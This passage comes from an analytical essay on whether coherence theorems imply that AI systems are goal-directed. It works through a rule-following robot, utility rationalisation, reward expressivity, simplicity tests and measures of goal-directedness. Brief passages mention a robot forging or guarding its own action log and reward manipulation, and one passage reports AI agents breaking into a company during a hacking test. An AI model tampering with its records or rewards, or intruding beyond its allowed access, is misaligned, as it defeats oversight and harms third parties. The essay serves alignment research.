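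The argument also depends on the robot being able to tell the settings apart. Suppose there is no lamp and the robot knows only that the box is on green with probability 0.7. If an open door is worth 1 and a shut door 0, beeping has an expected utility of 0.7 and repairing 0.3, so the preference for open doors strictly rationalises beeping. With the lamp, the robot can do better by beeping on green and repairing on red.

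The construction does not need a perfectly reliable lamp. If the lamp is accurate nine times in ten and the two settings are equally common, beeping opens the door with probability 0.9 on green and 0.1 on red. A strict rationalisation would still need u(X) > u(Y) on green and u(Y) > u(X) on red.

### When no preference is left

A robot that is indifferent between an open and a shut door might still care about something else, such as whether the room burns down. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, work out when a policy rules out every preference between outcomes.

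In Wentworth and Lorell's model, the agent sees the state of the world and chooses an action, which may depend on that state and the time. The state and action together determine the next state. Only the final state has value. They call the case trivial if all final states have the same value.

The example is an agent that can move from any state to any other in one step but always stays where it is. Such an agent could be a robot with three rooms to choose from, a workshop, a hall and a cupboard. It stays in the workshop when it could go to the hall, so the workshop must be worth at least as much as the hall. It also stays in the hall when it could go to the workshop, so the reverse must hold too. The same reasoning applies to the cupboard, so all three rooms must have equal value, which leaves only the trivial case.

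The general proof extends this reasoning to longer runs.

1. Assign values to the final states and work backwards. The value of an earlier state is the value of the best final state that the agent can still reach from it.
2. A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a next state with the highest available value.
3. Suppose the agent could move to A or B from either of two states, and the policy picks A from one and B from the other. Both moves can be optimal only if A and B have the same value.
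4. Under an optimal policy, A has the same value as the final state that the policy reaches from A, and likewise for B. Those two final states must therefore have equal value.
5. These equalities form chains. If X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, then X ties with Z. If the chains connect all the final states, only the trivial values fit.

If the chains leave at least two separate groups of final states, some non-trivial values fit the rule. Suppose the control box forces a tie between the open and the shut door, but the robot's rule happens to avoid fire whenever it can. A utility of 1 for either door position and 0 for a burnt room weakly rationalises the rule. If we add a setting in which beeping starts a fire and repairing leaves the door open, the robot beeps. The burnt room must therefore be worth at least as much as the open door, and all three states tie.

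Because the twitch-first rule ignores consequences, each new setting can require two more outcomes to have equal utility, and with enough variety in the settings, only a constant utility function is left. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) excludes constant functions by characterising a goal as a set of rewards over states, where the rewards are not all equal. On that definition, no goal would make the twitch-first rule optimal across such settings.

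The theorem relies on what the agent would do in states it may never visit. A robot that starts in the workshop and stays there produces a single history, and a utility of 1 for ending in the workshop fits that history. The ties appear only when we ask what the robot would have done in the hall. In a later exchange, Shah agreed that describing an agent as a maximiser is no longer vacuous once we know its counterfactual behaviour. But the argument he was criticising assumes only that a machine is intelligent or coherent, and he didn't see how to infer counterfactual behaviour from that.

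The theorem also assumes that the earlier steps have no value of their own. Wentworth and Lorell point out that we can make any policy optimal by choosing the rewards for those steps freely. They conclude that coherence restricts an agent mainly when it acts now to influence the distant future, and that a utility function for an incoherent agent must put most of its weight on the near term. The rank utility does this through its steep discount.

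Approximate maximisers face a looser version of the same restriction. If each choice may fall short of the best by up to ε, two states that had to tie may now differ by up to ε, and four final states connected by three such links could differ by up to 3ε. Wentworth and Lorell say that randomness in the effects of actions is easy to add, but that their proof fails if the agent can't see the current state. The door example still works if the lamp is unreliable, but it involves only a single choice and needs no values for earlier states.

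### Rewards for states and actions

Rewards in reinforcement learning normally fall between history-based and outcome-only utilities, because they may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such a reward can express in an environment with finitely many states and a fixed discount factor. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. To express a set of acceptable policies, a reward must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse.

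Abel and colleagues prove that for each kind of task, there are environments in which no such reward can express some task of that kind. Their main example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that use each action in exactly one state. Our robot would have such a task if it had to twitch on one lamp colour and beep on the other, in either combination. When both colours were equally likely and the robot acted once, we found that

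V(TT) + V(BB) = V(TB) + V(BT),

where TB means "twitch on green, beep on red". If TB and BT are both optimal with a value of 10, the right side is 20. Neither TT nor BB can exceed 10, so both must equal 10, and the unacceptable policies are optimal too. The same difficulty affects the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do.

Abel and Ho informally restate the theorem as though every finite environment contained such an inexpressible set, but the original theorem is only that some do. An environment with a single state contains none, because a reward of 1 for each acceptable action expresses the set of acceptable actions, whichever actions it contains.

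Inexpressible sets are not rare, though. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each condition of an experiment, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the policies in a set became less alike.

None of this excludes the twitch-first rule, which is a single policy. If the state includes the menu, Shah's function with a steep discount is a reward of this kind, and it makes the rule the only optimal policy. Abel and colleagues give one inexpressible task with a single acceptable policy, but the task is inexpressible only because another policy differs from the acceptable one in a state that the agent never reaches. So to exclude the rule, we have to forbid rewards for actions as well as rewards for past events.

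Another of their theorems is closer to the door example. A task may be expressible by some reward in each of several environments, even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. This problem does not arise for a single policy if the reward can depend on actions, since the reward of 1 for the prescribed action works everywhere. It can arise if the reward depends only on resulting states. Rewarding an open door makes beeping best on green, and rewarding a shut door makes it best on red, but no reward of this kind makes beeping best on both.

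### How finely may we describe an outcome?

The door example assumes that an open door is the same outcome whichever command opened it. Philosophers debated such assumptions long before Shah wrote. In *Rational preference*, Dreier (1996) asked what "utility" could mean if decision theory is to tell people how to act rationally.

Someone choosing between a battery, a bulb and a cable may seem to have circular preferences. But the choices happen at different times and against different alternatives, so the bulb they reject on Monday need not be the same option as the bulb they take on Tuesday. If we describe options this finely, no behaviour can reveal a circular preference. Dreier saw that this threatens to make the axioms trivial. Shah later read Dreier's paper and found basically all the technical content of his own essay in it.

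Dreier's solution was to ask people whether they were distinguishing the options so finely. Someone who says that the day made no difference has inconsistent preferences after all. This doesn't work for the twitch-first robot, because it can't answer the question.

Buchak writes in *Decision Theory* that philosophers are interested in the subject because they want to know how people ought to act and what people's actions reveal about their minds. Fine-grained descriptions cause little trouble for someone who wants advice, since they know which differences matter to them. They are more of a problem for an observer who has only behaviour to go on, such as anyone trying to infer a goal from the robot's beeps.

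John Broome wanted a limit on redescription that didn't depend on the chooser's testimony. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he described a man called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But when the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, Maurice goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. He can deny that his preferences are circular by saying that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from simply staying at home.

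Broome answered that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. If cowardice justifies such a preference, Maurice's choices involve four outcomes and are consistent, but otherwise they involve three and form a cycle.

We can apply Broome's test to the door as well. If the beep would wake a patient in the next room, that is a reason to prefer opening the door silently, and we should count the two ways of opening it as different outcomes. But the twitch-first robot beeps because "beep" comes before "repair" in the dictionary, which gives nobody a reason to prefer one outcome to the other. The two ways of opening the door are therefore the same outcome under Broome's test, so no utility function strictly rationalises the rule.

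This answer requires someone to judge which differences are worth caring about. Many decision theorists follow David Hume in thinking that reason can require our preferences to be consistent but can't tell us what to prefer. Broome argued that this view is unstable, because a demand for consistency rules nothing out until we know which outcomes count as the same. A follower of Hume could reply that each agent decides which outcomes count as the same, and decision theory starts from there. I find this convincing for Maurice, who has opinions about cowardice. For the robot, an observer would have to supply the opinion, so the verdict would depend on the observer.

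Amartya Sen questioned the idea of consistent choice itself in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). In one of his examples, a guest politely leaves the last apple in the basket but takes an apple when there are two. This violates property α, since removing one apple changes the guest's choice between the other apple and nothing. Sen also described someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, much like the robot that takes the second action on its list. People can also learn something from the menu, so you might accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but go home if the offer is tea or cocaine. Sen concluded that we can't call a set of choices inconsistent without knowing something about the chooser's aims.

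This defence doesn't help the twitch-first rule. A polite guest chooses differently because the menu has changed, but the robot can end up with an open or a shut door under either setting. The settings differ only in which command produces which result. To explain why the robot ends up with an open door under one setting and a shut door under the other, we would have to give it a preference about the commands themselves, which a utility function over outcomes alone can't represent.

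### States that record actions

A natural reply is that the state may include a record of past actions. If the robot keeps a log, "door open, log reads beep" and "door open, log reads repair" are different states, and a utility function can score them differently. The log can be as small as a single flag that starts raised and drops permanently the first time the robot breaks the rule. A utility function that assigns 1 to ending with the flag raised and 0 otherwise depends only on the final state, yet it strictly rationalises the rule.

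Engineers use the same trick on purpose. A reward machine is a small device that tracks the parts of a history that matter for a task. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that the machine keeps enough memory to turn a reward that depends on history into an ordinary one. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that once the memory of a similar device is part of the state, the agent can act optimally by looking only at the current state. A ban on rewarding actions therefore has no effect unless it also bans rewarding records of those actions.

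Real actions tend to leave records. A beep, for example, warms the air slightly, so a sufficiently detailed description of the room might reveal that it happened. Shah doubted that a restriction to world states would rescue the argument he was criticising unless the states were very coarse and included only features that humans care about. Choosing those features requires the same kind of judgement as Broome's test.

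But real records can be wrong, and this weakens the reply. Suppose a fault in the logger makes it write "repair" when the robot beeps and "beep" when it repairs, and the robot knows this. If a log entry of "beep" is worth 1 and any other entry is worth 0, the robot maximises utility by repairing, whereas the rule requires it to beep. This is the same problem as in the door example, with log entries in place of doors. A robot with this utility function might also forge entries or guard the logger, which would be pointless for one that simply follows the rule. The record restores a strict rationalisation only if nothing except the action can affect it, which is easy to stipulate in a formal model but would be hard to achieve in a real robot.

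### Caring about how things come about

Outcome-only utilities also exclude much that people care about. A runner who wants to win a medal would not be satisfied with stealing one. Someone may keep a promise even if breaking it would leave the world in the same state. If goals could concern only final states, we would have to say that these people's behaviour doesn't express their goals. Shah similarly wrote that utility functions over snapshots of the world can't capture everything we are interested in.

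If we widen the notion of an outcome to include "a medal won in a fair race", we need a reason to exclude "a door opened by the alphabetically first command". Broome's test excludes it because alphabetical order, unlike fairness, can't justify a preference. The formal distinction between states and histories can't separate the two descriptions, because both concern the past.

A reader of Shah's essay suggested a compromise: letting utility depend on how long the world spends in each state, but only linearly. This would exclude endless circular trading of a battery, a bulb and a cable. Suppose holding these objects is worth b, l and c per step. Three steps of swapping yield b + l + c, minus any payments, while three steps of holding the most valuable object yield three times the largest of b, l and c. Swapping can never yield more, and it ties only if the three objects are equally valuable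 and the swaps are free. If utility could depend on the history in any way, it could assign the most value to the bulb at one step, the cable at the next and the battery after that, which would make endless swapping optimal.

Under the compromise, an agent can care about how long something lasts but not how it arose, so the runner's medal is worth the same per day whether or not it was stolen.

### Why expect preferences over states?

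Shah accepted much of what these readers said. He agreed that the intended argument had been about states of the world, but replied that it then rested on an intuition, not a theorem. Since the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem leaves open what counts as an outcome, restricting outcomes to states of the world is an extra assumption. He asked why we should make that assumption about an AI system. He thought there could be good reasons, such as that people will want machines that pursue goals, but those reasons would support the conclusion independently of his construction and the criticisms of it.

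Wentworth and Lorell offer a partial answer. They argue that an agent working mainly toward long-range objectives has to be coherent about distant states, or it will do worse by its own objectives. This doesn't show that intelligent agents will be of this kind. A commenter on their theorem asked why we should expect a superintelligent machine to have preferences over the outcomes that humans think about.

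The same commenter argued that we can describe anything as optimising at a distance if we choose its target afterwards from whatever distant effects it has. I think the door example shows how to limit this freedom. We have to fix the target before changing the setting of the box, then see whether the agent changes its command to reach the same target, which the twitch-first robot doesn't do.

### Which functions fit which robots

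Utility functions that depend only on outcomes are no better at rationalising Shah's random policy than at rationalising the twitch-first rule. Suppose the robot can distinguish ten situations, and in each one command opens the door and the other shuts it. The policy picks a command for each situation at random, with equal probability. A strict rationalisation exists only if the chosen commands open the door in all ten situations or shut it in all ten. The chance of that is 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512.

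The table below shows how well each type of utility function fits three policies across all environments, including those where commands can swap their effects. "Strict" means some function of that type always makes the policy the only best one. "Weak" means that in some environments the policy can only tie for best, and "fails" means that in some environments it isn't among the best. For constant twitching, I assume twitching is always available and takes up the whole step. The random policy is again a table filled in beforehand.

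| Type of utility function | Always twitching | Twitch-first rule | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Taylor's function, γ below 1/2 | Strict | Fails if an action can restore twitching | Fails, except by luck |
| Rank utility, γ below 1/n | Strict | Strict | Fails, unless the table happens to follow a fixed list |
| Reward for current state and action, γ below 1/2 | Strict | Strict if the state includes the menu | Strict only if the table ignores earlier history |
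| History-based, γ below 1/2 | Strict | Strict | Strict |
| Outcome-only, no record of actions | Weak | Weak | Weak, except by luck |
| Outcome-only, with a record that only actions can change | Strict | Strict | Strict |

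## Can a demand for simplicity tell such a rule from a real goal?

We could require a utility function to be short, instead of limiting what it may depend on. David Krueger suggested something similar in the comment where he proposed the remedy for runs that can end. He called Shah's thesis correct and valuable, but thought that taking complexity into account could rescue most of the arguments Shah had criticised. He wrote that an effectively random policy would be a look-up table larger than the physical universe, and so probably impossible to build.

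### What a limit on length excludes

The usual measure of complexity is description length, the number of bits in the shortest computer program that outputs the thing in question. Suppose a robot can only twitch or beep, runs for 20 steps, and sees a green or red lamp between one action and the next. There is one possible sequence of lamp colours before the first action, two before the second, four before the third and 2¹⁹ before the twentieth. The robot's table therefore has

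1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 entries.

The table can leave out the robot's own past actions, because the earlier entries already determine them. If someone fills in the table by tossing a coin for each entry, recording it takes one bit per entry, or about 131 kilobytes in all. Fewer than one in 1,024 of the possible tables can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the table itself, because there are 2ᴺ tables with N entries but fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ programs that short.

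A utility function that strictly rationalises such a table in a simple environment must be about as long as the table. Given the function, a short program could try every policy and print the one with the highest expected utility, which is the table. If the function were much shorter than the table, the program and function together would be a short description of the table, and most tables have no short description.

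The limit on length is useful only for strict rationalisation, because a constant utility function is very short and makes every action optimal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) notes that modelling something as the optimiser of such a function makes no false predictions, but no informative ones either.

With 300 steps, the table would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so Krueger is right that nobody could store it. But Shah replied that one could still have a randomly twitching robot, and such a robot doesn't need the table. It could take its actions from radioactive decay, or from a pseudorandom number generator, which needs only a short program and a seed.

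### What it admits

The rank utility for the twitch-first rule fits on one line, as the sum over all t of γᵗ × (n − rₜ), where rₜ is the list position of the action taken at step t. Specifying the list adds little to the description's length, because "twitch first, then dictionary order" describes it completely. Even a list of a thousand actions in arbitrary order would take only about 8,530 bits, less than 1% of the length of the random table for 20 steps.

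In general, a policy with a short description also has a short utility function. Shah's function needs only a program for the policy and an instruction to compare the program's output with the robot's action. A limit on the utility function's length therefore separates simple behaviour from complicated behaviour, whether or not a goal produced it.

The limit could also exclude agents that do have goals. Armstrong and Mindermann cite writers in computer science, philosophy, neuroscience and economics who have argued that human values are complex. If those writers are right, a strict limit could classify the twitch-first robot as having a goal but not its human owner.

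Krueger also thought that intuitively incoherent agents are harder to build. He compared them to a machine that behaves as if it understands mathematics but believes 2 + 2 = 5. Shah replied that having coherent beliefs is different from having a goal, and Krueger granted that his comparison was only an analogy.

### Comparing a goal with a rule

We can instead ask whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a direct description does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explaining a system by its physical workings from explaining it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this distinction into a calculation. A "device" description specifies the output for each input, while an "agent" description specifies a utility function, which we maximise to work out the outputs.

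A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent, because its mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

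Orseau and colleagues start by giving the two kinds of description equal probability. After observing some behaviour, they calculate

P(agent) = G/(G + D),

where G is the average probability that the agent descriptions gave to the observed actions, and D is the same average for the device descriptions. Both averages are weighted. In the most general version, a device description that is ℓ bits long has weight 2⁻ℓ, so each extra bit halves its weight, and utility functions can have weights of the same kind.

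The experiments tested the method on an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device descriptions based each move on the square ahead and the previous move, which allows about 3 × 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. Both kinds of description allowed for errors, and the experiments used equal weights instead of weights based on description length.

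The table gives the negative natural logarithms of D and G, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
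| Heading for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

(The published figures for the wall-follower are inconsistent. The two scores differ by about 25.5, but the reported probability implies a difference of 17.2. The object is clearly a device either way.)

The direct route to the magenta balloon makes an agent about 940 times as probable as a device. The object that changed direction is better described as an agent only if agents can switch goals. Without switching, the agent description scored 92.1, which was worse than the device description.

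The twitch-first robot resembles the wall-follower, and we can apply the same formulas to it. Suppose we watch 20 steps of a longer run. The robot twitches ten times while its wire is intact. Then the wire is cut, so the robot can only beep or repair the wire, and it beeps ten times.

- **Device.** If the robot takes the same one of A actions T times in one situation, the probability is (A − 1)! × T!/(T + A − 1)!. This gives 1/66 for the twitches and 1/11 for the beeps, or 1/726 together.
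- **Agent that wants its limb to move.** Such an agent would twitch while the wire was sound and repair it once it was cut, so ten of the 20 choices were right. The formula, which averages over all possible error rates, gives 1/21 divided by the 184,756 ways to place ten right choices among 20, or about one in 3.9 million.

If limb movement is the only possible goal, the robot is about 5,300 times as likely to be a device.

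But suppose we add the rank utility as a second goal with equal weight. All 20 choices are right for that goal, so their probability under it is 1/21, and the average over the two goals is about 1/42. The robot is now about 17 times as likely to be an agent, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

Weighting by description length reverses the result again, but perhaps only slightly. Suppose Shah's function for the rule takes ten more bits to describe than the rule itself, because it adds an instruction to compare actions. The rule then has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the function. Both predict the same actions, so further observation never changes this ratio, but a different programming language could.

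A genuine goal has a similar problem. A device program can contain a utility function and an instruction to maximise it, so, as Orseau and colleagues point out, describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits. They consider penalising programs for their running time as well, which would count heavily against such a device. But agent descriptions aren't penalised for the maximisation, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of the utility function. If the rule takes 100 bits and Shah's function 110, the function's weight falls to 2⁻²²⁰, against 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for the rule. This decisively favours the rule, but only because we chose to double the penalty.

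*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that, for nearly all systems with inputs and outputs, whether they are meaningfully goal-directed depends on an arbitrary reference point. "Arbitrary" seems too strong. Someone who wants to know whether the robot will seize a repair drone has a good reason to consider goals about limb movement and ignore goals about alphabetical order, although that reason doesn't come from the robot's behaviour.

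### The shortest program that predicts the robot

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez suggested that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by modelling it as an expected-utility maximiser.

Fernandez imagined sending someone a program that predicts the twitching robot's behaviour. One candidate prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world and finds the action that best brings about the actual consequences of the robot's twitching. The second is longer and predicts no better, so the robot isn't goal-directed. He added that "it optimises whatever it actually does" is a bad theory of the robot because it predicts nothing in advance.

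For the twitch-first rule, a single line of the programming language Python is enough:

`"twitch" if "twitch" in menu else min(menu)`

Here `min` returns the name that comes first in the alphabet. Fernandez had in mind a maximiser with preferences and a reasonably accurate model of what would happen if it acted differently. This line contains no such model, and adding one would make it longer. A critic could object that the line already maximises earliness in the alphabet, but that does not make it a maximiser in Fernandez's sense.

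He also described a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if treating it as a maximiser is your best way to predict it. For example, you could work out a chess program's next move from its code, but it is usually quicker to ask what you would do if you wanted to win.

Shah replied that this proves too much as an argument about danger. For many people without technical expertise, the best model of a laptop treats it as pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This objection works against the looser version, which depends on what the observer knows. It is weaker against the shortest-program version, because the observer's ignorance doesn't affect program lengths and changing the programming language changes them by at most a constant.

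Shah also considered the proposal compatible with his own essay, because Fernandez was basing the argument about AI risk on goal-directedness.

Another commenter doubted that the test would help with a proposed design for an advanced AI. To learn whether a maximiser is the best model of the design, we would have to work out how the AI would behave and compare that with what various maximisers would do. By then we could probably answer the questions that matter, such as whether the AI will deceive us, without the test.

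### The same behaviour with the opposite goal

Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent pursues its goal well, apart from random errors. People also make systematic mistakes, so to infer a person's goal we have to infer the planner too. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't single out the right combination of planner and goal.

Each row of the table produces the twitch-first rule.

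| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises the discounted total | Rank utility |
| Minimises the discounted total | Rank utility with the sign reversed |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Shah's function |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Shah's function with the sign reversed |
| Follows the twitch-first rule whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |

Their argument has two steps:

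1. Any combination that produces a policy also describes it, because we can apply the planner to the reward. No combination can therefore be much shorter than the policy.
2. Given the policy, we can build each of the last three rows with a few more instructions. They are therefore almost as short as any combination can be.

This requires a programming language in which those few instructions are short. Someone could invent a language that gives the true combination a one-character name, but nobody would think such a language reasonable.

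Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a robot that likes to twitch from one that hates twitching but always does the worst thing for itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue at length, but don't prove, that for a human, the combinations we would find reasonable are considerably longer than the shortest ones. A reasonable combination has to include the size of each human bias. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers have influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so a reasonable combination would contain information that isn't in the behaviour.

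For the twitch-first robot, the last row of the table is arguably the correct description, since the robot follows a rule and has no goals. But the same preference for short descriptions would also let us conclude that a person has no goals, so simplicity alone doesn't justify treating the robot and the person differently.

Other measures of simplicity don't remove the problem. Counting computation time makes little difference, since a planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward's length fails because a reward of 0 for everything is as short as possible, and limiting only the planner's length fails because "take the highest immediate reward" is short too. Requiring the planner and the reward to have similar lengths would exclude the last three rows, but someone could build a new combination that uses one trick in some situations and another in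 the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that we can't get these from observation alone. Orseau and colleagues make one such assumption by treating agents as nearly optimal.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also follow Dennett, but their measure uses no prior probabilities or description lengths. They score how much better we can predict an agent by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

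For each level of success at the goal, they find the most random policy that achieves it. They then take the policy that best predicts the agent and compare its predictions with uniform guessing.

In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, which goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also uses 0.8, and its average log probability is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

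Guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. The maximum for one choice between two actions is 0.69. A mouse that always found the cheese would score this, and so would one that always avoided it, because MacDermott and colleagues measure how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whether or not the mouse succeeds.

They point out that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if we allow enough utility functions. They don't discuss a twitching robot, but one that has three actions and twitches ten times would score 10 × ln 3, or about 11, the highest possible score. This is why they recommend measuring goal-directedness towards variables that exclude the actions, such as states of the world. They also mention penalising complex utility functions instead. The rank utility is so short that this penalty would hardly affect it, so only excluding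 the actions works for the twitch-first rule.

We can test that approach on the control box, where a beep opens the door on green and shuts it on red, and a repair does the opposite. The robot always beeps. Its score for one choice, shown in the table, depends on how often the box is on green.

| Share of the time on green | Score towards its own commands | Score towards the door |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
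| 70% | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If both settings are equally common, a preference about the door doesn't help us predict the robot, but if the box is always on green, the robot looks exactly like one that wants the door open. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend on the situations where we observe the agent. They suggest that changing those situations might separate true goals from accidental ones, but leave this to future work.

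Their experiments also show that the goal that best predicts an agent may not be the one its builders gave it. An agent crossed a windy grid to a goal next to a cliff, and they enlarged the goal from one square to four. The agent's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But when they used a neural network to find the utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better.

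Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind is objective. They ask how we could tell whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Their point applies to the robot, since "twitch" and "twitch, or else take the first action in the dictionary" predict the same behaviour until someone cuts the wire. But once we have fixed a goal and a set of situations, a score of 0 for the door does mean that no preference about the door would help us to predict the robot in those situations.

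### Changing the task and looking inside

An agent can also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines goal-directedness as willingness to use a capability the model has, and reports that most of the models tested on four tasks were not fully goal-directed. This definition is hard to apply to the twitch-first robot, which repairs its wire only when nothing else is available and so rarely shows whether it can do so.

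In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed a language model's task while keeping the difficulty fixed, and also examined the model's internals. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025, to reach a goal square on a grid one move at a time, with ten runs on each of 300 grids.

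The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes don't make the task harder, and none produced a statistically significant difference in the model's performance. A robot that took the first of "down", "left", "right" and "up" in dictionary order would always go down, so it could reach a goal directly below it but would fail if someone swapped the start with the goal. The test therefore distinguishes this robot from one that is trying to reach the goal, without measuring the length of a utility function.

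They also added a key to some of the grids:

- When the model needed the key to open a door, it reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal.
- When they removed the door and the key became useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it.
- When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without a key.

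The result with the useless key suggests that the model does respond to its goal, but also acts partly from something closer to habit. These figures describe one small model on a simple task, and the researchers told it what its goal was, so they didn't have to discover an unknown one.

Arghal and colleagues trained separate programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with the map and the plans.

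Evidence about how agents work internally can distinguish agents that behave identically. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two programs for a poker player called Alice, who calls instead of folding. In one, she estimates from the cards that she will probably win, and calls because she wants the money. In the other, she judges from her opponent Bob's confidence that she will probably lose, and calls because she wants to flatter him. Both programs produce the same move, but their code points to opposite goals if its variables mean what their names suggest.

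A probe alone could not show that Shah's twitching robot had a goal, because the robot might have an excellent model of the world that has no connection to its motor. The probe could find an accurate map of the wiring and even a plan to repair it. We would also have to change the map or the plan and see whether the robot's next command changed.

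## Would training remove agents that follow such a rule?

Developers train most modern AI systems instead of writing their rules by hand, and training favours some behaviours over others. A robot that leaves its wire cut because "beep" comes before "repair" would score badly with a trainer who wanted its limb to move. So even though a utility function fits the twitch-first rule, training might make agents that follow it rare.

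### Yudkowsky's argument from training

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings on coherence Shah had set out to correct, made this argument in a 2026 comment under Shah's essay. He began with an agent that loses money through circular swaps. Reinforcement learning usually scores an agent on later outcomes, and circular behaviour lowers the score. Training therefore favours agents that behave as though they rank their options. Yudkowsky thought the same was true of living things, which act as if they have ranked desires in most of daily life.

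He then considered the objection that an agent might value the exact history in which it makes the circular swaps, in which case the swaps are not a mistake by its own standards. He answered that reinforcement learning in an arbitrary environment would "crush out" such preferences. His example was the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, as METR reported that August. He argued that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to carry out the attack.

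The twitch-first robot never cycles between options, because all its choices follow one ranking. Training could still remove it for giving up movement. Suppose we start with equal numbers of followers, which obey the twitch-first rule, and repairers, which mend a cut wire at once and otherwise twitch. Each run lasts ten steps, a repair takes one step and always works, and the trainer gives 1 point for each movement of the limb. If the wire is already cut when the run starts, a follower scores 0 and a repairer scores 9. After each round of runs, the trainer copies each kind in proportion to its average score. Real reinforcement learning is more complicated, but it also favours higher-scoring behaviour.

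| Share of runs with a cut wire | Follower's average | Repairer's average | Followers left after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.99 | 9.999 | 48.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 9.5 | About 1 in 87 trillion |

With one cut wire in ten, the ratio of repairers to followers grows by a factor of 9.9/9 = 1.1 each round, so after 50 rounds it is about 117 times as large. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works well when training often includes situations in which the rule does badly, but training that never includes them does not select against the rule.

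The result also depends on what the trainer scores. If the trainer used Shah's function, followers would get 10 in every run and repairers would get 9 whenever the wire was cut, so training would gradually remove the repairers. Some real training methods score actions. One, MONA, rewards an agent only for its present step and adds an overseer's judgement of the action, so the agent has no reason to plan several steps ahead to manipulate its reward. An overseer who approved of alphabetical order could use MONA to train a follower. But outcomes are often easier to score. For example, a firm knows a day's trading profit long before a court decides whether the trades were legal.

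### The missing premise

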